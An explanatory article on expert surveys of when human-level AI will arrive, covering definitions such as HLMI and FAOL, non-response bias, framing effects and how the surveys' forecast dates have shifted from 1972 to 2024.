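# Expert surveys on when human-level AI will arrive, and the problem of non-response bias

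## What these surveys measure

In expert surveys on human-level AI, researchers estimate when machines will be able to do what people do. The practice goes back at least to 1972, when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. The largest surveys have been the rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, conducted in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Results usually reach the public as a single year. For the latest round, conducted in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, that year was 2042, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The combined answers imply an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by then.

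People who have to plan want such dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, lists officials setting national policy, investors allocating capital and laboratory heads planning research. Prominent people also give dates, but these change quickly and serve more than one purpose. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought in December 2025 that artificial general intelligence could be five to ten years off. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030, and later that year 2028 or 2029. He also acknowledged, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, that he intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Surveyors ask hundreds or thousands of researchers the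 same question, most of whom have no such audience, and publish the answers anonymously.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), they argue that AI researchers are worth surveying because they know the technology and have watched it develop. They also acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that speed up or slow down a technology.

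### What counts as human level

Michie asked about "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" and let his respondents decide what that meant. Forty years later the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a more precise question. They considered the term "human-level intelligence" elusive and likely to provoke resistance, and they avoided "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because those terms would tie the questionnaire to particular groups. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people hold.

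ESPAI uses the same term as Müller and Bostrom, HLMI, but defines it more strictly. Grace and colleagues told their respondents that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom's definition required machines to perform as well as a typical human in most professions. Comparing the years from the two surveys therefore means comparing two different events. The definitions are easy to confuse, and Sarma and colleagues do so when they attach the older wording to the ESPAI results. Unless noted otherwise, HLMI here means the ESPAI version.

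That version is demanding in some respects. "Every task" includes physical work, such as wiring a house, as well as desk work. Cost also counts, so a machine that drafts contracts better than any lawyer, but at twice the lawyer's fee, does not meet the condition. The wording is lenient in other respects. Respondents are to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. A single machine does not have to do everything, so a thousand specialized systems that together covered all tasks would qualify.

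The definition ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." If machines could perform every operation better and more cheaply than surgeons, but hospitals kept employing surgeons for another thirty years out of caution or because the law required it, the survey would count surgery as automated from the start of those thirty years. For narrower tasks in the same questionnaire, Grace and colleagues defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, should it choose to.

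A capability can exist long before it is widely used. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably changes the economy. They cite research on American manufacturing, where productivity rose across the sector two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will take as long, since software spreads faster than wiring. Either way, a researcher can without contradiction expect HLMI in 2040 and mass unemployment much later or never.

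ESPAI also includes a question about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Like the HLMI question, it includes an instruction to think of feasibility, so Sarma and colleagues are mistaken when they write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. The difference is that HLMI is about tasks and FAOL is about whole occupations. In the latest round, the even-chance year for FAOL was 2098, 56 years after the one for HLMI. This gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts has no settled explanation for it. A headline that gives one of these years as the date of "human-level AI" leaves out the other forecast.

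"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is looser still. It has no standard meaning, so each survey that uses the term has to define it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts and skilled forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys at intervals, defines AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). The panel's median date for AGI was 2050. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can say what would make the prediction true.

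LEAP's bar is higher than HLMI's in one respect and lower in others. A machine that outperformed the best legal researchers at three times their price would count towards AGI for LEAP but not towards HLMI. The lifting and washing that a nurse does matters only for HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses a third standard. It requires machines collectively to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019, with no condition on cost.

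These differences partly explain why some results look absurd side by side. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. That requires far less than doing 90% of tasks, let alone all of them. The percentage itself deserves little weight because the poll was small and a media outlet ran it.

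Superintelligence is a higher threshold than any of these. Müller and Bostrom quote Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists, and then to say how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years, or within thirty. ESPAI has a similar question. Because the answers are conditional rather than direct forecasts of a date, a respondent who thinks HLMI is centuries away can still think superintelligence would follow it quickly. Converting such an answer into a calendar year requires adding it to a forecast for HLMI, which brings in that forecast's uncertainty.

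### One respondent's forecast

Few researchers would seriously name a single year for any of these events, so surveyors ask for probabilities. Suppose the ESPAI questionnaire asked a respondent in October 2023 in how many years she thought HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible, and she answered 5, 20 and 50. These answers match the median raw replies for that round, which Adamczewski (2024) tabulates in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

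Counting from 2023, she has put the chance at 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043 and 90% by 2073. Write F(t) for the probability that HLMI has become feasible by year t. She has fixed three points on the curve F:

F(2028) = 0.10, F(2043) = 0.50, F(2073) = 0.90

A curve of this sort is a cumulative distribution. It can never fall, because anything that has happened by 2043 has also happened by 2044. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 participants because the probability fell in later years.

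Her answers imply a 10% chance that HLMI arrives by 2028, 40% that it arrives between 2028 and 2043, 40% that it arrives in the thirty years after that, and 10% that it arrives after 2073 or never. Her 50% year, 2043, is the year by which she thinks HLMI is as likely as not to have arrived, rather than the year in which she expects it. She gives 2043 itself a chance of perhaps 2%, and arrival in 2035 or 2060 would be compatible with her answers. She gave no probability for 2033. A straight line between her first two points makes it about 23%, but a different curve through the same points would give a somewhat different figure, and the analyst has to choose the curve.

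The published results are curves averaged over many respondents. In 2023 the combined curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Adamczewski advises against summarizing such a curve by its 50% year and would rather quote two points, such as the years at which it passes 20% and 80%. Two points show the respondents' uncertainty but not their disagreement with one another, which is also large. Readers can easily mistake a narrow confidence band around the combined curve for consensus. The band for 2023 was narrower than the one for 2022, even though the respondents had not moved closer together. Grace and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the larger number of replies, which made the estimate of the average more precise.

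### Who is asked and who replies

Suppose a company wants to know how long its staff spend travelling to work. It emails all 400 people on the payroll, and 60 reply, with an average journey of 57 minutes. The payroll is the sampling frame, the list from which the surveyor draws the people to invite. The response rate is the share of those invited who take part, here 15%. Now suppose that people with long journeys were keener to reply because they had something to complain about, and that the other 340 travel for 37 minutes on average. The true average for all 400 is then 40 minutes, so the survey's result is 17 minutes too high. This error is non-response bias, which arises when the people who reply differ from those who don't on the thing being measured.

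In any survey, a low response rate causes bias only when people's reasons for not replying are related to what is being measured. If the 340 had failed to reply because they were on holiday, and holidays had nothing to do with the length of the journey, the 60 replies would have given roughly the right answer. Collecting more replies does not remove the bias if the same kinds of people reply. With 4,000 staff, 600 replies and the same pattern of complaint, the estimate would again be 57 minutes.

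The latest ESPAI round sampled from researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. Researchers with an unusually early or late 50% year, the year by which they give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving, may be more willing to respond. Grace and colleagues call this participation bias. The choice of whom to invite can also bias the result. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and that people who work on building general intelligence might well be inclined to expect it early.

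Müller and Bostrom wrote to the hundred most-cited authors in the field that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only if nearly everybody answered, and asked them to reply "even (or especially) if" they thought the exercise futile. Twenty-nine replied. Their condition is stricter than necessary, because missing replies don't bias the results if people's reasons for not answering are unrelated to their views. But nobody can tell from the replies alone whether that was true here.

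### Describing opinion and predicting events

How much this matters depends on what the survey is for. One use is to describe what AI researchers believe. Müller and Bostrom said their aim was to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions. Such a description has value even if the beliefs turn out to be wrong. When Müller and Bostrom wrote, some people feared superintelligence within decades and others dismissed it as science fiction, so it was worth finding out how many experts held each view.

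The other use of these surveys is to predict when HLMI will arrive. Müller and Bostrom move towards this use within a paragraph of their disclaimer, when they argue that the experts' view should be reason enough to study the impact of superintelligence before it is too late. That argument works only if the experts' view is at least some evidence about the future.

Non-response bias directly affects a survey's accuracy as a description of what researchers believe. Suppose the researchers who replied give, on average, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2042, while the average 50% year among all researchers is 2055. Then the sentence "AI researchers put the even-chance date at 2042" is false, regardless of when human-level AI arrives. The effect on a survey's accuracy as a prediction is less direct, because that also depends on whether researchers' beliefs are correct. A survey with a 100% response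 rate would accurately report researchers' opinion, but its prediction would still be thirty years off if that opinion were. Non-response bias could even make the prediction more accurate, if those who reply happen to be better judges than those who don't.

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents' predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth, because on many questions the answers differ so much that only a few can be close to right, and apparently minor changes of wording shift them a great deal. They also note that in other fields the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging cancels errors that fall on both sides of the truth, but it doesn't correct an error that most researchers share or bias in who chose to reply.

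## What researchers have answered since 1972

Researchers have answered at least a dozen surveys on human-level machines since 1972. Only the four ESPAI rounds used the same questions with similar groups of people each time. The others polled between 21 people at a conference and several hundred published authors, and most used their own definitions of human-level AI, so their forecast dates can't be compared to find a trend.

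### The early polls

In 1972 Michie asked his 67 computer scientists how many years would pass before machines showed adult human intelligence. Nobody chose five years, 1% chose ten, 17% twenty and 19% fifty, so 37% expected human-level machines by 2022. Another 25% expected it to take more than fifty years. These figures add up to 62%, so more than a third of the group presumably gave no date. Müller and Bostrom, who reproduce the figures from Michie's graph, found almost no other detail in his account. Michie also asked about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

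In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop there that launched the field. The audience voted on multiple-choice questions. The organizers never published the results, but Müller, who had been in the audience, later obtained them. In one question, people chose the earliest date at which machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 votes, 50 went to "more than 50 years" and 50 to "never". Only nine people chose a date within 25 years. The audience included every living participant of the original workshop, so it was not hostile to AI. The wording may have encouraged the "never" votes, since "every other aspect" could include emotion or consciousness as well as ability.

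Three years later Baum and the Goertzels surveyed 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence, on paper and not anonymously. The respondents' 50% years were 2030 for a machine passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test, in which it has to pass for a human in conversation, and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 answers at a conference with a similar crowd, and the median 50% year for human-level machine intelligence was 2050. Both groups were far more confident than the Dartmouth audience, which fits Walsh's remark about people who work on general intelligence.

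Müller and Bostrom tried to reach beyond such crowds by polling four groups from November 2012 into 2013. The PT-AI group had attended a conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, and its members were mostly theorists, often skeptical of large claims. The AGI group had attended two conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence and its risks. EETN is the Greek association of AI researchers, and TOP100 was the list of most-cited authors. For each of three probabilities, respondents picked the year between 2012 and 5000 by which they thought HLMI would be that likely to exist, or ticked "never". They also estimated how likely superintelligence was within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. The table gives the median answers.

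| Group | Answers | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

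The overall 50% year, 2040, is the same as that of the AGI group, which was by far the largest. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050, so Müller and Bostrom's summary, "around 2040-2050", is fairer than the single year. The TOP100 row is the best guide to what the field's most established researchers thought in 2013, though that group is small.

### From 2016 to 2024

The 2016 round of ESPAI, with 352 respondents, was the first large survey on the subject. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported its results. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061, and gave FAOL a 50% chance by 2136. The median individual answers for FAOL were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. Counted from 2016, the median answer for a 50% chance is 2116, twenty years earlier than in the combined forecast.

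In 2017 Walsh asked about 300 experts in AI and robotics when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI, using Müller and Bostrom's definition. Their median answer was in the early 2060s. He also asked people outside the field, who expected such machines decades sooner. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people and found a 50% chance by 2060.

*Forecasting Extreme Labor Displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020) reports a 2018 survey of people attending AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years, by about 2043, and 99% within 50 years, by about 2068. Given that 25-year gap, it is odd that Zhang and colleagues, who asked about 90% of tasks, got almost the same year as the 2016 ESPAI round, where the question covered all tasks, though respondents may pay less attention to the exact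 definition than the people who write it.

ESPAI returned in the summer of 2022 with 738 respondents, drawn from a random half of the authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 10% year for HLMI was 2029 and the 50% year was 2060, one year earlier than in 2016. The 50% year for FAOL moved in the other direction, from 2136 to 2164. (Some accounts, including Portfolio's, print 2059 for HLMI. Grace and colleagues also give the 2022 forecast as 37 years, which takes a reader counting from 2022 to 2059.)

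The October 2023 round covered all the authors at six venues and drew 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,714 gave usable forecasts for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, because the questionnaire assigned each person only some of the questions. The combined forecast now gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents left after it removed people invited by mistake. Its page *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but also lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. According to Portfolio, both 50% years moved earlier again, to 2042 and 2098.

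| Fieldwork | Survey | Who answered | Answers | What machines must be able to do | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | British and American computer scientists | 67 | Show adult human intelligence | – | – | – |
| 2006 | AI@50 | Conference audience | 123 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | – | – | – |
| 2009 | Baum and the Goertzels | AGI conference attendees | 21 | Pass a school exam / pass the Turing test / do Nobel-level research | – | 2030 / 2040 / 2045 | – |
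| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Conference attendees | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | – | 2050 | – |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Four groups of experts | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2016 | ESPAI | Authors at two conferences | 352 | HLMI | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| | | | | FAOL | – | 2136 | – |
| 2017 | Walsh | AI and robotics experts | about 300 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | – | early 2060s | – |
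| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Attendees of AI conferences | – | 90% of paid tasks / 99% of paid tasks | – | about 2043 / about 2068 | – |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | Authors at two conferences | 524 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | – | 2060 | – |
| June–August 2022 | ESPAI | Authors at two conferences | 738 | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 | – |
| | | | | FAOL | – | 2164 | – |
| October 2023 | ESPAI | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | – |
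| | | | | FAOL | 2037 | 2116 | – |
| December 2024 | ESPAI | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | HLMI | – | 2042 | – |
| | | | | FAOL | – | 2098 | – |

ESPAI also asks about 90% chances, but its published headline dates stop at 50%. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data, the combined forecast for HLMI under the original method passes 20% in 2031 and 80% only in 2110. For FAOL, it passes 80% in 2843. That last date depends heavily on the shape of the curve that analysts draw through each respondent's three points, so it is not a reliable guide to what respondents believe.

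The answers in the newest large survey of AI researchers are two years old. AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 still listed the results as "coming soon", and the group published them eleven months later. The respondents had seen none of the systems released in 2025 and 2026, so the same questionnaire might produce different answers today.

The small Cybernews poll of October 2026 is newer but much weaker evidence. According to Playtech, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together, about two thirds thought AGI already existed or would by 2031. But 52.4% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have thought that both the breakthrough and AGI had already arrived or would arrive within five years.

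### How the date moved

In the ESPAI surveys, the 50% year for HLMI was 45 years off in 2016, about 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The passage of time accounts for eight of the 27 years by which the wait shrank, and a change of view accounts for the other 19. This differs from the pattern Müller and Bostrom remarked on, in which predictions of human-level AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever anyone asks. Under that pattern, the 50% year would move one year later with each passing year.

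Nearly all of that change came after the summer of 2022. The date had hardly moved in the previous six years, even though the first large language models appeared in that time. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and 2023 brought two widely signed open letters on AI risk and many proposals for regulation. Grace and colleagues list these events as the background to their survey. They did not ask respondents what had changed their minds, so it is plausible but untested that these events caused the shift.

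The drop could have come from the new sample, because the 2023 round invited authors from four venues that the 2022 round had left out, and they may have expected HLMI sooner. Grace and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences used in 2022, and found that their opinions closely matched those of the full sample. Chance is also a very unlikely explanation. Among respondents who named a number of years for given probabilities, the shift between rounds was statistically significant for both HLMI (p = .0001) and FAOL (p = .0052). Because each round draws a fresh sample, the surveys show that the average answer moved but not whether particular researchers revised their forecasts.

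Forecasts for nearer goals changed less. ESPAI asks when AI will be able to do specific things, such as fold laundry as well as a clothing-store employee or write a bestselling novel. The 2022 and 2023 rounds had 32 such tasks in common. Respondents in 2023 gave earlier dates for 21 of them and later dates for 11, and on average the 50% year came forward by one year. A task already expected within a decade cannot come forward by 13 years, so the smaller shift is partly arithmetic. But it suggests that the events of 2023 changed researchers' expectations about human-level AI more than about nearer tasks.

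The changes since 2016 are even more mixed. Of 18 tasks from the 2016 questionnaire, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds. So did three of the four occupations that ESPAI asks about: surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson. The exception was AI researcher, which respondents now expected machines to take over sooner than they had in 2016. Some of this delay is to be expected, because a task that respondents in 2016 expected by 2022 has to get a later date if respondents in 2022 still thought it out of reach. The FAOL date also moved later at first, by 28 years in 2022, and then moved 48 years earlier in 2023. Only in the latest two rounds was it earlier than in 2016.

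In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, a majority of respondents said their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, while between 10% and 18% said the first half had been faster. The 2023 questionnaire also asked what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their area had covered since they joined it. Grace and colleagues extended each answer forward at the same average speed. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, not far from the 24 years obtained by asking about HLMI directly. This mildly supports the HLMI date, though each projection covers one area and HLMI requires all of them.

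### What researchers expect after human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave median probabilities of 10% that superintelligence would arrive within two years of HLMI and 75% that it would arrive within thirty. The abstract reports this as an expectation that systems "will move on to superintelligence in less than 30 years". That overstates the view of the most-cited researchers in the sample, whose median for thirty years was 50%. The AGI group's median of 90% again raised the overall figure.

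Combining these answers with the HLMI forecast gives a rough lower limit for the probability of superintelligence by a given year. Write F(t), as before, for the probability of HLMI by year t, and p for the probability of superintelligence within thirty years of it. If the length of the gap does not depend on when HLMI arrives, then

P(superintelligence by year t + 30) ≥ F(t) × p

Someone who held the median view on both questions in the Müller and Bostrom survey would give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and superintelligence a 75% chance of following within 30 years, which implies at least a 37.5% chance of superintelligence by 2070. The median views of the most-cited researchers, 50% by 2050 and 50% within 30 years after that, imply at least a 25% chance by 2080. The full probabilities would be higher, because HLMI could arrive after 2040 or 2050 and superintelligence could still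 follow by 2070 or 2080.

One of ESPAI's three questions about what follows HLMI is close to Müller and Bostrom's and concerns AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions. In 2023, the median answers were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty, up from 50% within thirty in 2016. ESPAI's HLMI was already more capable than Müller and Bostrom's, so the remaining step should have seemed easier. Even so, ESPAI's thirty-year figures are lower than the 75% that Müller and Bostrom found, and close to the 50% from the most-cited authors. Differences in who answered seem to have affected the results more than the size of the step.

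ESPAI respondents also estimated the probability that global technological progress would speed up dramatically after HLMI. The median estimates were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty years in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023.

For the remaining question, respondents rated how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further progress, including progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was "even chance", meaning 41% to 60%. Grace and colleagues conclude from the three questions together that the median participant did not expect an intelligence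 explosion but gave the possibility substantial weight.

The typical respondent gave an even chance that an argument for explosive progress within five years was right, but only a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI. The two answers are more consistent than they may look because they count from different points. HLMI is defined by what machines could do, whereas the argument starts when AI does nearly all research and development. Laboratories might take some time to hand research over to machines that could do all of it more cheaply than people.

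More recent evidence is thin and shows no sign of agreement. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier AI companies and universities. They still disagreed about whether recursive improvement, in which AI builds better AI, would lead to an intelligence explosion, when one would happen, and how dangerous it would be. Because the sample was small and chosen for prominence, the interviews are useful for understanding the researchers' reasoning but can't show how common each view is.

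In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of respondents said AI systems could already improve themselves with little human help, and 21.4% expected this within two years. Another 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years, and 2.9% ruled it out. Respondents were more cautious about superintelligence: 5.9% thought it already existed, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years.

Researchers have also estimated how likely human-level AI is to turn out well or badly for humanity. Müller and Bostrom present these estimates under the heading of superintelligence, although their question only told respondents to assume HLMI. On average, respondents gave a 52% chance of good or extremely good long-run outcomes and a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad ones. The AGI group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, and the most-cited authors put it at 8%. In ESPAI, the median probability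 of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. A separate question in the 2024 round, on extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, had a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and an average of 18.3%.

### How far apart the respondents are

A median year doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median 50% year was 2040, but the mean was 2081 and the standard deviation was 153 years. For the 90% year, the median was 2075, the mean 2183 and the standard deviation 396 years. The groups' 50% years differed by at most ten years, so nearly all of the disagreement was between individuals within the same group.

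These standard deviations exaggerate the typical distance between two respondents, because a few extreme answers dominate them. Respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000. If one person among 163 answers 5000 instead of 2040, the mean rises by about 18 years while the median barely changes, which is a good reason to report medians.

In this survey, seven of the 170 respondents answered "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI, and 28 did so for a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. If they also left them out of the medians, the 50% year would hardly change, but the 90% year would be too early. The headline claim that experts thought HLMI 90% likely by 2075 would then omit the most skeptical sixth of respondents. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median of all 170 answers is the 85th earliest, which is about 60% of the way through the 142 answers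 that named a year, instead of halfway.

Opinions about an intelligence explosion were spread almost evenly in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 12% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Half therefore put the probability below 40%, and the median fell on the border between "unlikely" and "about even". It would be accurate to say that the median researcher gave the argument roughly even odds, but only about a fifth of respondents chose that answer.

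Some of the variation in forecasts follows where respondents studied. In every ESPAI round up to 2023, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. In 2016, the Asian group forecast 30 years and the North American group 74. In 2023, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than all other respondents combined. Neither years in the field nor citation count was significantly related to respondents' HLMI forecasts.

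## How the wording of the question moves the date

For each milestone, ESPAI respondents completed three pairs of a year and a probability rather than drawing a full curve. Grace and colleagues used two versions of the question. One gave the years and asked for probabilities, and the other gave the probabilities and asked for years.

In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years framing, they estimated how likely the milestone was to be feasible by three future points, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For HLMI, the furthest point was 40 years instead of 50. Grace and colleagues explain that this was a mistake in an earlier round, which they kept so that the results would stay comparable. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent to one framing for the whole questionnaire,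 with equal chances of either.

### Supplying the year or supplying the probability

Both framings measure the same curve of probability over time. Someone who believed in 2023 that HLMI had an even chance of arriving by 2043 should have answered "20 years" when asked how long until the probability reached 50%, and "50%" when asked for the probability within 20 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the framings as logically equivalent, except that they pick out different points on the curve.

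Respondents gave different dates when asked two equivalent forms of the question. In 2023, those who supplied probabilities put the 50% point for HLMI 34 years away, in 2057, while those who supplied years put it 17 years away, in 2040. The published date of 2047 comes from averaging the curves of both groups.

The difference is already there in the raw replies, before any curve-fitting. Adamczewski tabulates them for 2023, and the medians are as follows.

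| What the respondent supplied | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

The typical respondent who supplied years gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within twenty. The typical respondent who supplied probabilities put both points twice as far away, at ten and forty years.

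The same thing happened with narrower questions. Respondents who supplied probabilities gave a median 50% chance that machines could fully take over the job of retail salesperson by 2043. Among respondents who supplied the year for a 50% chance, 2043 was at the 85th percentile, so most gave an earlier year. Asking for probabilities by fixed years also produced systematically later dates in both 2016 and 2022. The 2016 team saw a framing effect in all of its prediction questions and in its pilot studies. Its regression on individual HLMI forecasts implies that supplying years instead of probabilities shortened the wait by about 29%, but the estimate is imprecise (p = .044) because that round had a smaller sample.

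Part of the difference may come from how easily a skeptic can express doubt in each version. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can write 0% or 5% for any year. In the other version, they have to name a number of years for a 90% chance, or type "never" into a box meant for a number. Hardly anyone typed "never". Grace and colleagues entered that answer as 100,000,000 years, so even one raises the average enormously. The averages in Adamczewski's tables are low enough that at most four of the roughly 875 people who gave a 90% year for HLMI could have answered "never", and nobody could have done so for 50%. Müller and Bostrom offered a "never" option, and 28 of their 170 respondents chose it for 90%, although their version of HLMI was easier to reach. Their respondents differed in other ways too, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

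No one knows which framing gives the better forecast. Psychologists who study forecasting had documented the difference before 2016, but the 2016 team found no clear guidance in that research on which framing is more accurate, so it gave the two equal weight.

The wording of the question also makes surveys harder to compare. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, so it is fairer to compare their result with ESPAI's earlier date, which comes from respondents who also supplied years. Comparisons between ESPAI rounds are safer, because every round used both framings in the same way. Among respondents who supplied years, the average 50% point for HLMI, after trimming extreme answers, came 12.5 years closer between 2022 and 2023 (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4 years), which is close to the 13-year shift in the published date. But the gap between the two framings within the 2023 round was 17 years,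 which is larger than that shift.

### Every task and every job

A second pair of questions produced a much larger gap. The software again assigned respondents at random, this time to a question about either HLMI or FAOL. The two definitions are nearly the same, except that HLMI covers every task and FAOL every occupation. Even the FAOL definition calls a job a "task" for machines to carry out.

The questions also differ in their instructions and in what precedes them. The HLMI question, as reproduced in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), ends with an instruction to assume "that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL question has no such instruction, and it comes at the end of a series. Respondents first said when machines would be able to take over the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They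 then named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last that machines could take over, and said when that would happen. Finally, they gave a date for all occupations.

Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, a surgeon's included. With F again standing for the probability that a milestone has become feasible by year t, a consistent person's answers must satisfy

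F(HLMI, t) ≤ F(FAOL, t) ≤ F(surgeon, t)

HLMI should therefore come no earlier than FAOL. In every round it came decades earlier.

| Round | Wait for a 50% chance of HLMI | Wait for a 50% chance of FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 years | 122 years | 77 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 38 years | 142 years | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 years | 93 years | 69 years | 3.9 |
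| 2024 | 18 years | 74 years | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates has narrowed from 104 years to 56 since 2022, but this is weak evidence of growing consistency, because both dates have also come closer and the wait for FAOL has grown in each round as a multiple of the wait for HLMI. (Grace and colleagues give the 2016 date for FAOL as both 2136 and 2138; 122 years from 2016 is 2138.)

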